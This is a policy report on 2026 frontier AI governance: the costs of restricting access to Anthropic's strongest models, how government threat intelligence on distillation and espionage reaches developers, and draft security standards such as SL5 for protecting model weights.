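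Anthropic's 2026 results support the view that a developer can afford a short delay in selling its strongest model. From 7 April to the end of June, Anthropic's strongest model was on general sale for only three days. Revenue in the April to June quarter was still $11.6 billion, almost two and a half times the previous quarter's, which was the company's fastest growth of the year. In the next quarter, with Fable 5 back on sale, revenue grew by 47 per cent. Anthropic might have grown even faster in the spring if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone.

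In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi suggests several possible reasons for the slower growth that followed: Fable's data-retention rules, customers' dislike of several Opus models and competition from GPT-6 Astra. Any growth lost to the retention rules may be partly a cost of safety, since developers keep records of requests to look for misuse.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. If the new model is released later as a result, the commercial effect is similar to that of limiting which customers get access. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

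Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of how much a company expects to lose, because companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks, according to an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic could also afford the wait, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A smaller developer with the same fixed costs might not survive a month's delay to its only important product.

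Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It kept earning money from these customers while it investigated them. Some may have done nothing dangerous, because the rules include commercial terms. But catching them sooner would have reduced Anthropic's revenue.

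### Defenders outside the partner lists

By September, more than 11,900 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, about 60 for every Glasswing partner. From the spring, a company with a security team could apply to OpenAI for a less filtered model. But an ordinary business that wanted to run one of the Mythos models on its own code had to wait until Claude Security offered it in August, about four months after the first partners got access. By the end of that month, anyone, including attackers, could download GLM-5.3. The restriction therefore gave many businesses little or no head start over attackers on code that only the businesses themselves could check.

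Small firms and hospitals buy most of their software, so their protection depends mainly on their suppliers. A hospital that used only Glasswing partners' products may have received fixes as early as anyone, while one that relied on a small medical software company outside the programme may have waited much longer.

Anthropic admitted healthcare organisations in June, but each new partner had to meet its security requirements first, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. The condition is sensible because a careless partner could let outsiders use the model, but it favours organisations that already have security staff. A clinic with one technician would probably fail to qualify, even though it needs the help more. Even with access, the clinic might not gain much, since someone has to sort real flaws from false alarms and then write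 and install the repairs.

Some open-source maintainers already had more vulnerability reports from Anthropic than they could handle. Access to the model might have helped them write fixes faster. But if everyone had got the model in April, maintainers would have received reports from many people at once, as well as attacks from people who chose to exploit the flaws they found instead of reporting them. Restriction may have left these maintainers better off than an immediate general release would have.

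### Foreign customers and allies

On 12 June, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). Businesses abroad had almost no time to prepare and lost the model for at least 18 days, although they could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

American customers lost the model too, because Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners. If it had been able to, an international company's team in Chicago could have kept a tool that its colleagues in Toronto, or a Canadian at the next desk, were not allowed to use. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order and alleged that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information on users' citizenship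 and nationality, so foreign customers may have to give up some privacy to keep their access.

Restricted access may do lasting damage to other countries' trust in American AI. The Stimson Center warned at the end of June that countries might decide not to depend on American AI and would probably turn to Chinese models instead. Usage did move that way over the summer. Yeni Şafak reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for building web applications, in August, up from 13 per cent in April.

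The June order may have contributed to this, but we can't tell how much from the Vercel figures. Z.ai and Moonshot released much better open-weight models during the same months, and open models are often cheaper. The overall share also combines American customers with foreign ones, and Chinese models with European ones. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, so developers may have moved mostly cheap, high-volume work to open models and kept paying Anthropic for harder tasks. Anthropic's total revenue rose by almost half in the quarter after the order. Customers did not leave its models in large numbers overall, although a fall in one country could easily go unnoticed in a total that large.

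### Competitors of the chosen firms

Early access can keep helping a large firm after its competitors get the same model. A security company that joined Glasswing in April could learn how to get good results from the model and repair its own products before its competitors repaired theirs. If it also built the model into a product, it could sign customers to contracts of a year or more. A competitor that got the model in August would then have to persuade those customers to switch.

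This worry applies most clearly to the first partners, many of which, such as Apple and JPMorganChase, were among the largest companies in their industries. It applies less to the utilities that joined in June, because a water company that repairs its systems early does not take customers from a software firm.

It is also hard to argue that Anthropic was using the programme against its competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that three of the first partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell AI models that compete with Claude and also rent computers to Anthropic. But Anthropic could hardly have left them out, because it has committed to pay them at least $269 billion in total and two of them own part of the company. This gave them leverage that a small cloud provider did not have.

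The membership lists therefore show that large firms got an advantage first, but not whether it won them any customers or whether smaller competitors would have made good use of the same access.

### The case for a short delay

Those who favour restriction can accept every drawback described so far and still argue that some abilities do more harm than good until defenders have repaired their software. The case for delay weakens as those repairs are made. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a hacking model would cause 100 units of extra harm in the first month, but that repairs would reduce the harm from a release to 50 units in the second month and 25 in the third. Suppose each month of delay also means that people without the model lose 40 units of benefit. The first month of delay then produces a net gain of 60 units and the second a gain of 10, but the third produces a loss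 of 15, so the developer should release the model after two months.

A restriction can reasonably last longer if it burdens users less. Fable 5's filters, for example, had little effect on most customers. If filters like these reduced the monthly burden in the example from 40 units to 5, keeping them for the third month would be worthwhile. The same reasoning counts against broad restrictions such as the June order, which blocked harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

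Giving defenders the model also reduces the benefits lost to a delay. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to write convincing fake text (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview to people who could repair software, so some of the benefits arrived during the delay.

Releasing a model too late is also easier to correct than releasing it too early, because a developer cannot take back published weights. This argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, though doing so does not undo attacks that have already happened.

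The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it objects to making restriction the usual response. If developers delay every new model by two months for everyone outside a chosen group, those outsiders will always be two months behind the firms inside it.

### Measuring both sides

Developers, software suppliers and governments could measure much of this with data they hold or could collect.

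| Question | Data that would help answer it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a delay cost a developer? | Spending by similar customers who got the same model at different times | Developers |
| Were excluded organisations protected later or worse? | Time from the discovery of a flaw to an installed repair, and later break-ins, inside and outside the programmes | Software suppliers, insurers |
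| Did foreign customers leave? | Monthly spending by country and by model, before and after June 2026 | Developers, cloud companies |
| Did early access entrench large firms? | Contracts won and renewed by admitted firms and by similar firms left out | The firms, competition authorities |
| How much harm did the delay prevent? | Attacks on flaws that the restricted model had found, dated against the repairs | Security companies, government agencies |

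Simply comparing break-ins at partners and excluded firms would be misleading, because Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most. Attackers probably target such organisations more often, so partners could suffer more break-ins than excluded firms even if early access protected them well. A fairer test would compare how quickly partners that joined in April and similar organisations that joined in June repaired their software during the eight weeks when only the April group had the model.

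## What can government threat intelligence add?

A government can share threat intelligence to help a developer protect its model without taking the model away from any customer. Developers also see things that government agencies miss, so both sides have to share information.

### What each side can see

An intelligence agency can intercept a foreign spy service's messages or recruit someone inside it. It may learn that the service is targeting an engineer at a particular company before anyone has approached the engineer. When a Google engineer reported a suspected spy he had met at his gym, Google had little evidence beyond her behaviour. An agency already watching her employers could have confirmed the suspicion and warned other developers about her.

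Agencies also see attacks on other industries. If hackers use a rented server against a telephone company in March, an AI developer that knows the server's address can look for it in its own records in April. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits such cooperation with containing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that targeted American telecommunications networks, and with getting information to 80 other countries. This account is somewhat one-sided, since the firm advises large companies and relies on praise from the FBI, which took part in the cooperation.

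CSET points out that government agencies have long experience of running buildings at different levels of security, and can share good practice even when the intelligence itself is too sensitive to pass on.

Developers know what people do with their models. Suppose a hacker employed by a foreign army uses Claude to improve malicious software. An agency might know the hacker's name and employer but not that the account exists, while Anthropic might see the requests but know only a false name and a payment card. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, suggests that developers report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous requests and answers, signs of foreign targeting, and capabilities they discover in their models. An agency needs to know what the models can do to judge whether a plot it has heard about is realistic.

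### From a secret source to a changed defence

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a source inside a foreign intelligence service gives the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a list of 40 servers that the service has rented to break into an American AI developer. The information then has to pass through five steps:

1. An analyst recognises that the list matters to the developer. If it mentions only the name of a program for running large models, an analyst who knows little about AI may miss the connection.
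2. The agency removes anything that could expose the source. It can write the report with a "tear line", below which the text leaves out the most secret details so that more people may read it. If only three people in the foreign service knew about the servers, the agency may decide that it can't share the addresses at all.
3. An official delivers the report to an employee of the developer who has a security clearance. Hersman expects few employees to have one, because clearing private staff is slow and limited to US citizens. The cleared employee may not be allowed to tell the engineers who run the developer's network everything they need to know.
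4. The engineers search their records for the addresses, block them and replace any stolen passwords.
5. The developer tells the agency which accounts the hackers used and what they tried to reach, and the agency uses this to look for the rest of the operation.

If the first four steps take 4, 10, 3 and 2 days, the engineers block the servers on day 19. Hackers who change servers every two weeks will already have moved. A description of their methods would stay useful longer, because renting a new server is much easier than developing a new way of breaking in.

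The fifth step can fail because the developer doesn't want to admit that it was hacked. OpenAI reportedly never told the authorities about the theft of its data in 2023. If a victim doesn't report a theft, the agencies can't warn the next target and don't find out whether their earlier warnings helped.

### The September 2026 warning on distillation

The most detailed public warning so far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said copying from American models was the core of these companies' strategy rather than an addition to their own research.

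The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. If an American developer blocked one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. When companies adapt that quickly, a warning that takes 19 days to arrive is too late for tracking individual accounts.

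#### How good is the evidence?

The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the companies.

Some of the details don't fit the public record. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, or someone may have carelessly merged two lists. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but that model is open-weight, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade any restrictions to use it.

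These oddities don't undermine the main accusation, which American developers had already made from their own records. But they make the other claims harder to trust, and readers without a security clearance can't see the intelligence behind them. Readers also can't tell from the number of tokens how much the copying mattered. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of what a developer uses in pretraining, but fine-tuning needs far fewer tokens than pretraining does.

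#### What was new to the developers?

Some of the agencies' warning repeated what developers had found themselves. SecureWorld says the agencies cited companies' own disclosures of networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by February, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, had also publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

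The agencies could add a view of activity across companies. If a Chinese developer divides its requests equally among Claude, GPT and Gemini, each American developer sees only a third of them and may mistake the sender for a busy customer. The warning named the models that each Chinese company had used, so a developer that had noticed only the requests to its own model could see that they were part of a larger effort. It also described signs of distillation for cloud providers and resellers, which may have no staff looking for it.

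#### What could developers do with it?

The first of the agencies' three recommendations was to look for signs of distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives more detail on these signs, which include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Developers could already see all of this in their own records. But a software company that runs automated tests all night produces some of the same signs.

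The second was to give suspected copiers worse training material without telling them. A developer can shorten the model's reasoning, vary its style or pass requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had done something similar when it launched Fable 5 in June, and apologised after AI researchers objected. To avoid that problem, the agencies recommended that developers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. But a developer can only tell the researchers it knows about, and it may not be able to distinguish a graduate student with an ordinary subscription from any other heavy user.

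The third was for developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare the addresses, query volumes and timing they see, which can reveal one campaign behind accounts that seem unrelated. This is the most promising of the three because no company can do it alone, but SecureWorld found that the agencies did not say who should organise it or what legal protection the participants would have.

The agencies made the warning public, so developers could read it without security clearances. The Chinese companies can read it too, and can avoid detection by adding pauses between requests or making their accounts behave less alike. Developers probably gained more from official support for stricter identity checks than from any single sign it listed.

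In an April memo, the White House said the government would share information about distillation with American developers and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Uren doubted that the plan would worry China's developers. The public warning came four and a half months after the memo, though officials may have briefed companies privately in the meantime.

### Existing channels

#### Gold Eagle

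The executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with other agencies and with companies that volunteered. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the defence department run it together. It mostly deals with a different problem from the warning on distillation, since it collects information about flaws that attackers could use rather than about who is attacking.

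A person or company that finds a software flaw, often with AI, can report it to Gold Eagle, which checks the report, looks for duplicates and helps decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle passes qualifying reports to VINCE, an older platform where the finder, the software's maker and a neutral coordinator can agree on a repair and when to publish it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE and to companies' own work.

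Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE. The government funds the institute, whose rules generally bar it from competing with private companies, so software makers have less reason to fear that it will exploit their secrets. However, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that the institute owes its sponsor, the defence department, full disclosure of its affairs, which companies may not expect when they submit a confidential report.

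Gold Eagle could help with the backlog that Project Glasswing exposed. Volunteers who maintain open-source software don't want duplicate reports, and they need to know which flaws are most urgent. Someone still has to write each repair, and an official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would help (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN). The White House would not say which companies were taking part.

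SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering companies to make them, and that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day. The White House promised repairs at unprecedented speed and scale. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts thought the promises overblown, though it seemed possible that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. That more modest aim fits its coordinating role.

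#### Industry bodies

Developers can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. In March 2025, its members announced an agreement to exchange information on flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. CSET suggests that the Forum could also be a contact point for security agencies, letting them reach several developers at once.

SecureWorld wrote in September 2026 that competing developers had no established way to share the information the agencies wanted. This overlooks the Forum's information-sharing agreement, but the Forum is a group of large companies. Many of the alleged requests came through resellers, some of which make money by hiding the traffic that the Forum's members want to find.

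The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a centre with a wider membership, led by the Department of Homeland Security and serving critical infrastructure in general. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already have such centres, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where members warn one another about attacks. A power company that uses AI needs to know about attacks on AI systems, but not how spies are approaching OpenAI's engineers, so a centre for both power companies and AI developers would have to separate the information it gives each group.

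### Legal protection for sharing

A developer that hands over records of its customers' activity may break privacy law, reveal its secrets or give someone grounds to sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite having the same initials, reduces these risks. Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion About Authorities* explains that the act protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information with the government or each other, if they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The act also protects trade secrets and exempts some of the shared information from public-records requests.

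Congress let the act expire on 30 September 2025, revived it for short periods, and let it lapse again briefly in early 2026. Congress extended it again that September, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the new expiry date as 11 December 2026. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035, but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address free-speech concerns, as the main obstacle to a long extension.

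The lapses may matter less than industry groups suggest. These groups warned Congress that Gold Eagle depended on the act, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse in autumn 2025 seemed to have little effect on sharing. However, companies had reason to expect a quick renewal then, and the extension in February 2026 covered the gap retroactively. If Congress let the act expire permanently, companies' lawyers might well be more cautious.

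Even while the act is in force, it may not cover what AI developers most want to share. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Distillation through paid subscriptions might fall under that exclusion, although false identities and attempts to defeat safeguards make it look more like an attack. A suspicious offer of money to an engineer, or a customer's questions about growing a virus, fits the definition even less well.

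K&L Gates warns that a company reporting to Gold Eagle through a university's platform should not assume this counts as sharing the report with the government, which may be necessary for legal protection. People who search for flaws have weaker protection. Justice Department policy tells prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith, but a later administration could change that policy, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

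#### Can competitors share?

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making secret agreements. The 2015 act exempts the exchange of cyber threat information, so two developers can compare the addresses of servers that attacked them. If they also agreed not to serve a particular company, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott rather than a security measure, especially if the company turned out to be a legitimate rival.

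Hersman cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed data sharing need not break antitrust law. She proposes that developers send their data to a central body, which would remove names and combine the data before anyone else sees it. Each developer could then decide for itself how to treat a customer. This should work for spotting general patterns but is less useful for identifying a specific group of accounts, because a developer can't block an account that the central body has made anonymous.

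### A fusion centre or a single contact point

A developer that finds a suspicious account may not know whether to call the FBI, CISA, the NSA or the Commerce Department. If six developers each deal with six agencies, they need 36 arrangements, but only 12 if every developer and agency deals with one centre instead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has therefore proposed a single federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks, according to Hersman. The name comes from fusion centres, which combine reports from different agencies.

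Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has a more detailed plan for an AI Threat Fusion Center. Government and company staff with security clearances would work there with secret intelligence and developers' reports, and test models against classified information. They would write assessments at several levels of secrecy so that engineers without clearances could use the results. She suggests starting with biological weapons, because there are already channels for reporting cyberattacks but nothing comparable for reporting a customer who seems to be developing a pathogen.

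Hersman's main reason is that cooperation is hard to improvise in a crisis. When the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the government and the company disagreed about how serious the problem was, and Hersman blames this partly on a lack of shared facts. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed agencies to build partnerships with AI companies for sharing threat intelligence. She thinks the memorandum treats these partnerships as a series of separate arrangements and focuses too much on cyberattacks.

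The June order also shows why developers might be reluctant to share information. A developer that tells a government centre that its new model is good at designing pathogens gives officials a reason to block the model. Hersman would forbid using shared information to punish or regulate, keep the centre separate from law enforcement, and give companies a part in running it. These rules would help with ordinary cases. But officials who learned of a grave danger through the centre would probably act on it despite a promise to the developer, and many people would want them to.

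Export controls create a similar problem. Hersman points out that a developer can face civil or criminal penalties for sharing controlled information about weapons, so its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. A centre could tell developers what they may share and with whom, but she thinks Congress may have to change the law as well.

A centre holding details of every developer's weaknesses and the agencies' best intelligence would also be an obvious target for spies. Hersman wants it to fill gaps rather than replace existing channels, which would limit the damage from a single theft, but developers would still have to deal with several agencies.

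### Would better intelligence change much?

CSET favours sharing threat intelligence partly because agencies can do much of it under existing law and at low cost. But developers would still make all their own decisions and could ignore a warning. OpenAI's staff reportedly told its leaders for years that foreign governments could easily obtain sensitive information, so a lack of warnings does not explain why the company did not do more to protect it.

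Developers are most likely to act when a threat affects their business. Distillation helps competitors, so developers have a strong reason to stop it, although the copiers are also paying customers. Acting on a warning that a foreign intelligence service wants to tamper with training data is harder, because the developer might have to slow its research to guard against an attack it has never seen, and the officials giving the warning can't fully explain how they know.

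Intelligence would also have done little to prevent several of the known break-ins. Hacktron and Cathedral got into OpenAI and Anthropic through flaws in outside suppliers' software, and neither was working for a foreign government that an agency might have been watching. Better maintenance and fewer powerful accounts would have helped more.

Threat intelligence might have helped more in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of secretly recording meetings. If an agency had known earlier about his alleged Saudi contacts, it could have warned OpenAI, which might have found the recorder sooner. But plenty of foreign employees have relatives or friends who work for their home governments. Reporting all such contacts to employers would put many innocent people under suspicion, but waiting for proof might mean warning the company too late.

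Agencies also need enough people who understand both spying and AI. CSET says the Department of Homeland Security and its partner agencies need more AI expertise. CISA, part of that department, helped write the distillation warning and helps run Gold Eagle, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget. A smaller CISA could still publish general advice, but it would struggle to investigate thousands of reports and answer each developer quickly.

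Companies could lend staff to make up for this. Hersman suggests temporary postings and shared costs, because government salaries can't match those at AI developers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a reserve of experts whom the government vets in advance. An engineer on loan from OpenAI would understand a strange pattern of requests much faster than most officials. But that engineer might also read about weaknesses at Anthropic before returning to OpenAI, so a centre that relied on borrowed staff would have to withhold some of its most useful information from some of its best experts.

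## What would a security standard demand, and who would enforce it?

A security standard is harder for a developer to ignore than a warning from an intelligence agency, because it lists what the developer must do and lets someone check whether the developer has done it. How much harder depends on who checks and on the consequences of failing.

### Turning an aim into something an inspector can check

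A security standard meant to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights has to set requirements that an inspector can check. An inspector can't check whether the aim itself has been met, because even the developer may not notice a theft.

Security standards can prescribe either measures or results. To take an invented example, a standard might require a device that limits outgoing data on every link from the machines that hold the weights, and set the limit at 50 gigabytes a month. The inspector finds the device and reads its setting. A standard that prescribes a result might instead require that a team of hired attackers with one employee's password fail to copy the weights in a month of trying. The developer then chooses its own defences, and the inspector watches the test.

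*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared the security rules of American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, healthcare and payment cards. It found that rules prescribing specific measures are easier to understand and enforce, but sometimes don't suit the site. For example, requiring a fence around every place that stores dangerous chemicals makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where better locks on one building would do more. Rules that prescribe results let each site look for the cheapest defence that works, but a regulator then has to judge every site's plan, and a small firm may have nobody who can write one.

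Several industries mix the two. The rules for chemical plants applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and required those sites to achieve 18 results but let them choose how.

A standard that prescribes results rather than specific measures would suit AI developers in one respect, because their systems differ and change quickly. But testing for those results is least informative about the attackers that matter most. If hired testers fail to steal a model's weights, criminals with similar skills would probably fail too, though an intelligence agency with a stock of undisclosed software flaws might still succeed. A standard meant to stop such an agency has to prescribe many measures, and nobody can be sure that together they are enough.

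### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is the most detailed attempt at a standard for the top security level. Thiergart and colleagues issued version 0.1 in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work a year earlier with about 100 security engineers and specialists from AI developers, government and data centres. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head contributed to it, but their companies don't necessarily accept the draft, which has no legal force. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

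The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Many of the catalogue's entries leave blanks for each organisation to fill in. The overlay keeps NIST's wording, fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance. In one entry, for example, NIST lets each organisation choose how often to rescreen its staff. The overlay sets the interval at 18 months for staff with the least access and 13 months for those with the most. A company that already follows NIST's catalogue can see what it would have to add.

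The draft covers ten families of controls:

| Family | An example of what the draft adds |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two people must authorise any operation on the weights |
| Configuration management | Only tested and signed programs may run where the weights are |
| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity to one another before they exchange data |
| Physical protection | Entrances with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague |
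| Programme management | A team from security, legal and personnel departments watches for disloyal insiders |
| Personnel security | Staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances |
| Acquisition | Contracts with chip makers specify security features before the chip's design is final |
| Supply chain | Inspectors examine critical hardware for tampering, for instance with X-rays |
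| Communications protection | Two encryption devices from different makers protect every link between sites |
| System integrity | Chips refuse any program or firmware without a valid signature |

The draft would require more than the locked server rooms and reference checks that ordinary companies use. A room where staff can reach protected information would need a continuous barrier on every side, including the floor and ceiling, and would normally have no windows. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would have to stay outside, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The racks that hold the weights would need shielding, because spies can recover information from the radio signals that electronics give off.

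#### What a commercial service could not meet

NIST's catalogue calls for separating the publicly accessible parts of a network from the internal parts. The overlay marks this as "not applicable" because an SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a developer could not run ChatGPT or Claude as a public service from one.

Thiergart and colleagues use a different kind of company as their main example: a developer whose models do nearly all of its AI research, so that it gains more from using them than from selling them. Such a developer could keep its best model inside the closed network and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centres. The draft lets each developer designate which of its models need SL5 protection, so a developer could comply fully while giving the model it sells much less protection.

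Other demands can't yet be met, even on a closed network. Chips lack some of the required protections, and they have no built-in way to stop someone from combining several approved operations into an unapproved one that leaks data. A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors them, and the Task Force hasn't decided how to screen people who are not US citizens. The strongest encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. A developer would probably need government help to reach SL5.

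The draft also omits some figures that an inspector would need. It requires hardware to limit how much data leaves the machines holding the weights, but lets the developer set the limit. An inspector could confirm that the hardware is there but not that the limit is strict enough. RAND's 2024 report did suggest figures, but they were tentative.

The draft's weakest point is that it lets the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a building meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance. Refusing to certify a building may delay the employer's most important project, so a security chief would be under strong pressure to approve it.

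#### Does publishing a standard help attackers?

Publishing security requirements lets chip makers design for them and outside experts find their mistakes. Spies also learn what they have to defeat, but an intelligence agency will expect guards, encryption and isolated networks anyway. The draft does not reveal where a particular developer puts its sensors or which employees hold the keys, and those details can stay in a confidential plan that only the inspector reads.

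Secret rules also burden companies that aren't part of the discussions with officials, because a small company can't budget for requirements it can't read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia had just attended a White House meeting about regulating frontier models.

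The objection is stronger for inspection results. Attackers can also learn where to look from a public notice that a developer has failed an inspection. A regulator could reduce this danger by waiting to publish the notice until the developer has fixed the fault.

### NIST, defence contracts and the European Union

NIST's general catalogue omits much of what is specific to AI. Mitch and colleagues looked for each of the 126 measures in RAND's levels SL2 to SL4 in the catalogue and in four other sets of rules. Some of the most important measures had no detailed standard in any of the five. These included monitoring how programs use the weights, regularly testing security by trying to steal the developer's own weights, and keeping four independent layers of defence. In their published policies, developers cite different combinations of existing standards, so a customer can't easily compare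 one developer with another.

In August 2025 NIST proposed its own overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. It normally consults widely before settling a text, which makes companies more likely to accept the result but takes time. To speed this up, it has begun a pilot project that publishes early drafts of AI standards for comment. Mitch and colleagues warn that a hurried standard might lock in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

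In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directed the defence department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to include it in its contracts. This could close a gap that Mitch and colleagues describe. Federal agencies can already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the same controls to the networks where they build the models, so a thief could target those networks instead.

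The European Union goes further, because its AI Act binds developers whether or not they sell to a government. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. It is hard to check whether security is "adequate", so a Code of Practice from July 2025 offers developers a recognised way to comply. A developer that signs the Code must state which attackers it means to withstand, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others it expects. It then adopts the measures in the Code's appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives.

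The Code excuses a developer from these security measures if a more capable model's weights are already public. This is sensible, since an attacker could download the better model instead of stealing the weaker one. But open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within months, so the duty could lapse within a year of a model's release. Developers and officials could also disagree about which model is more capable, because open-weight models may match a closed one at finding flaws well before they match it at exploiting them.

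The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the Code, but must still obey the law and show in some other way that its security is adequate.

### What went wrong in other industries

The strongest finding from the other industries is that companies' own assurances are unreliable. The US health department at first relied mostly on self-assessments to enforce the security rules for patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread failures, and many of the organisations lacked basic safeguards. The defence department also let its contractors vouch for themselves. In 2019 auditors found that some had not introduced multifactor authentication, which requires proof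 of identity besides a password. The department now makes many contractors hire independent assessors.

Independent checks can fail too. According to Mitch and colleagues, the number of investigators enforcing the health rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point only 60 covered more than a million organisations. In the payment card industry, companies must pass automated scans for security flaws. Researchers found that some scanners missed well-known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

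These cases support the common complaint that paperwork replaces security. A company can complete every form and still be easy to steal from, especially if the inspector only reads the forms. Trying to break in is a better test. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, for example, began with a flaw in a supplier's software that a review of paperwork would probably not have revealed. Because there are few frontier developers, a regulator with 60 inspectors could send several to each one for months.

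Standards also go out of date. A 2020 review found that officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer considered it relevant. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023, so the agency could not enforce the old version either. AI changes faster than chemical plants do. A standard that prescribes results should last longer than one that prescribes a device, but somebody still has to revise the measures that inspectors check.

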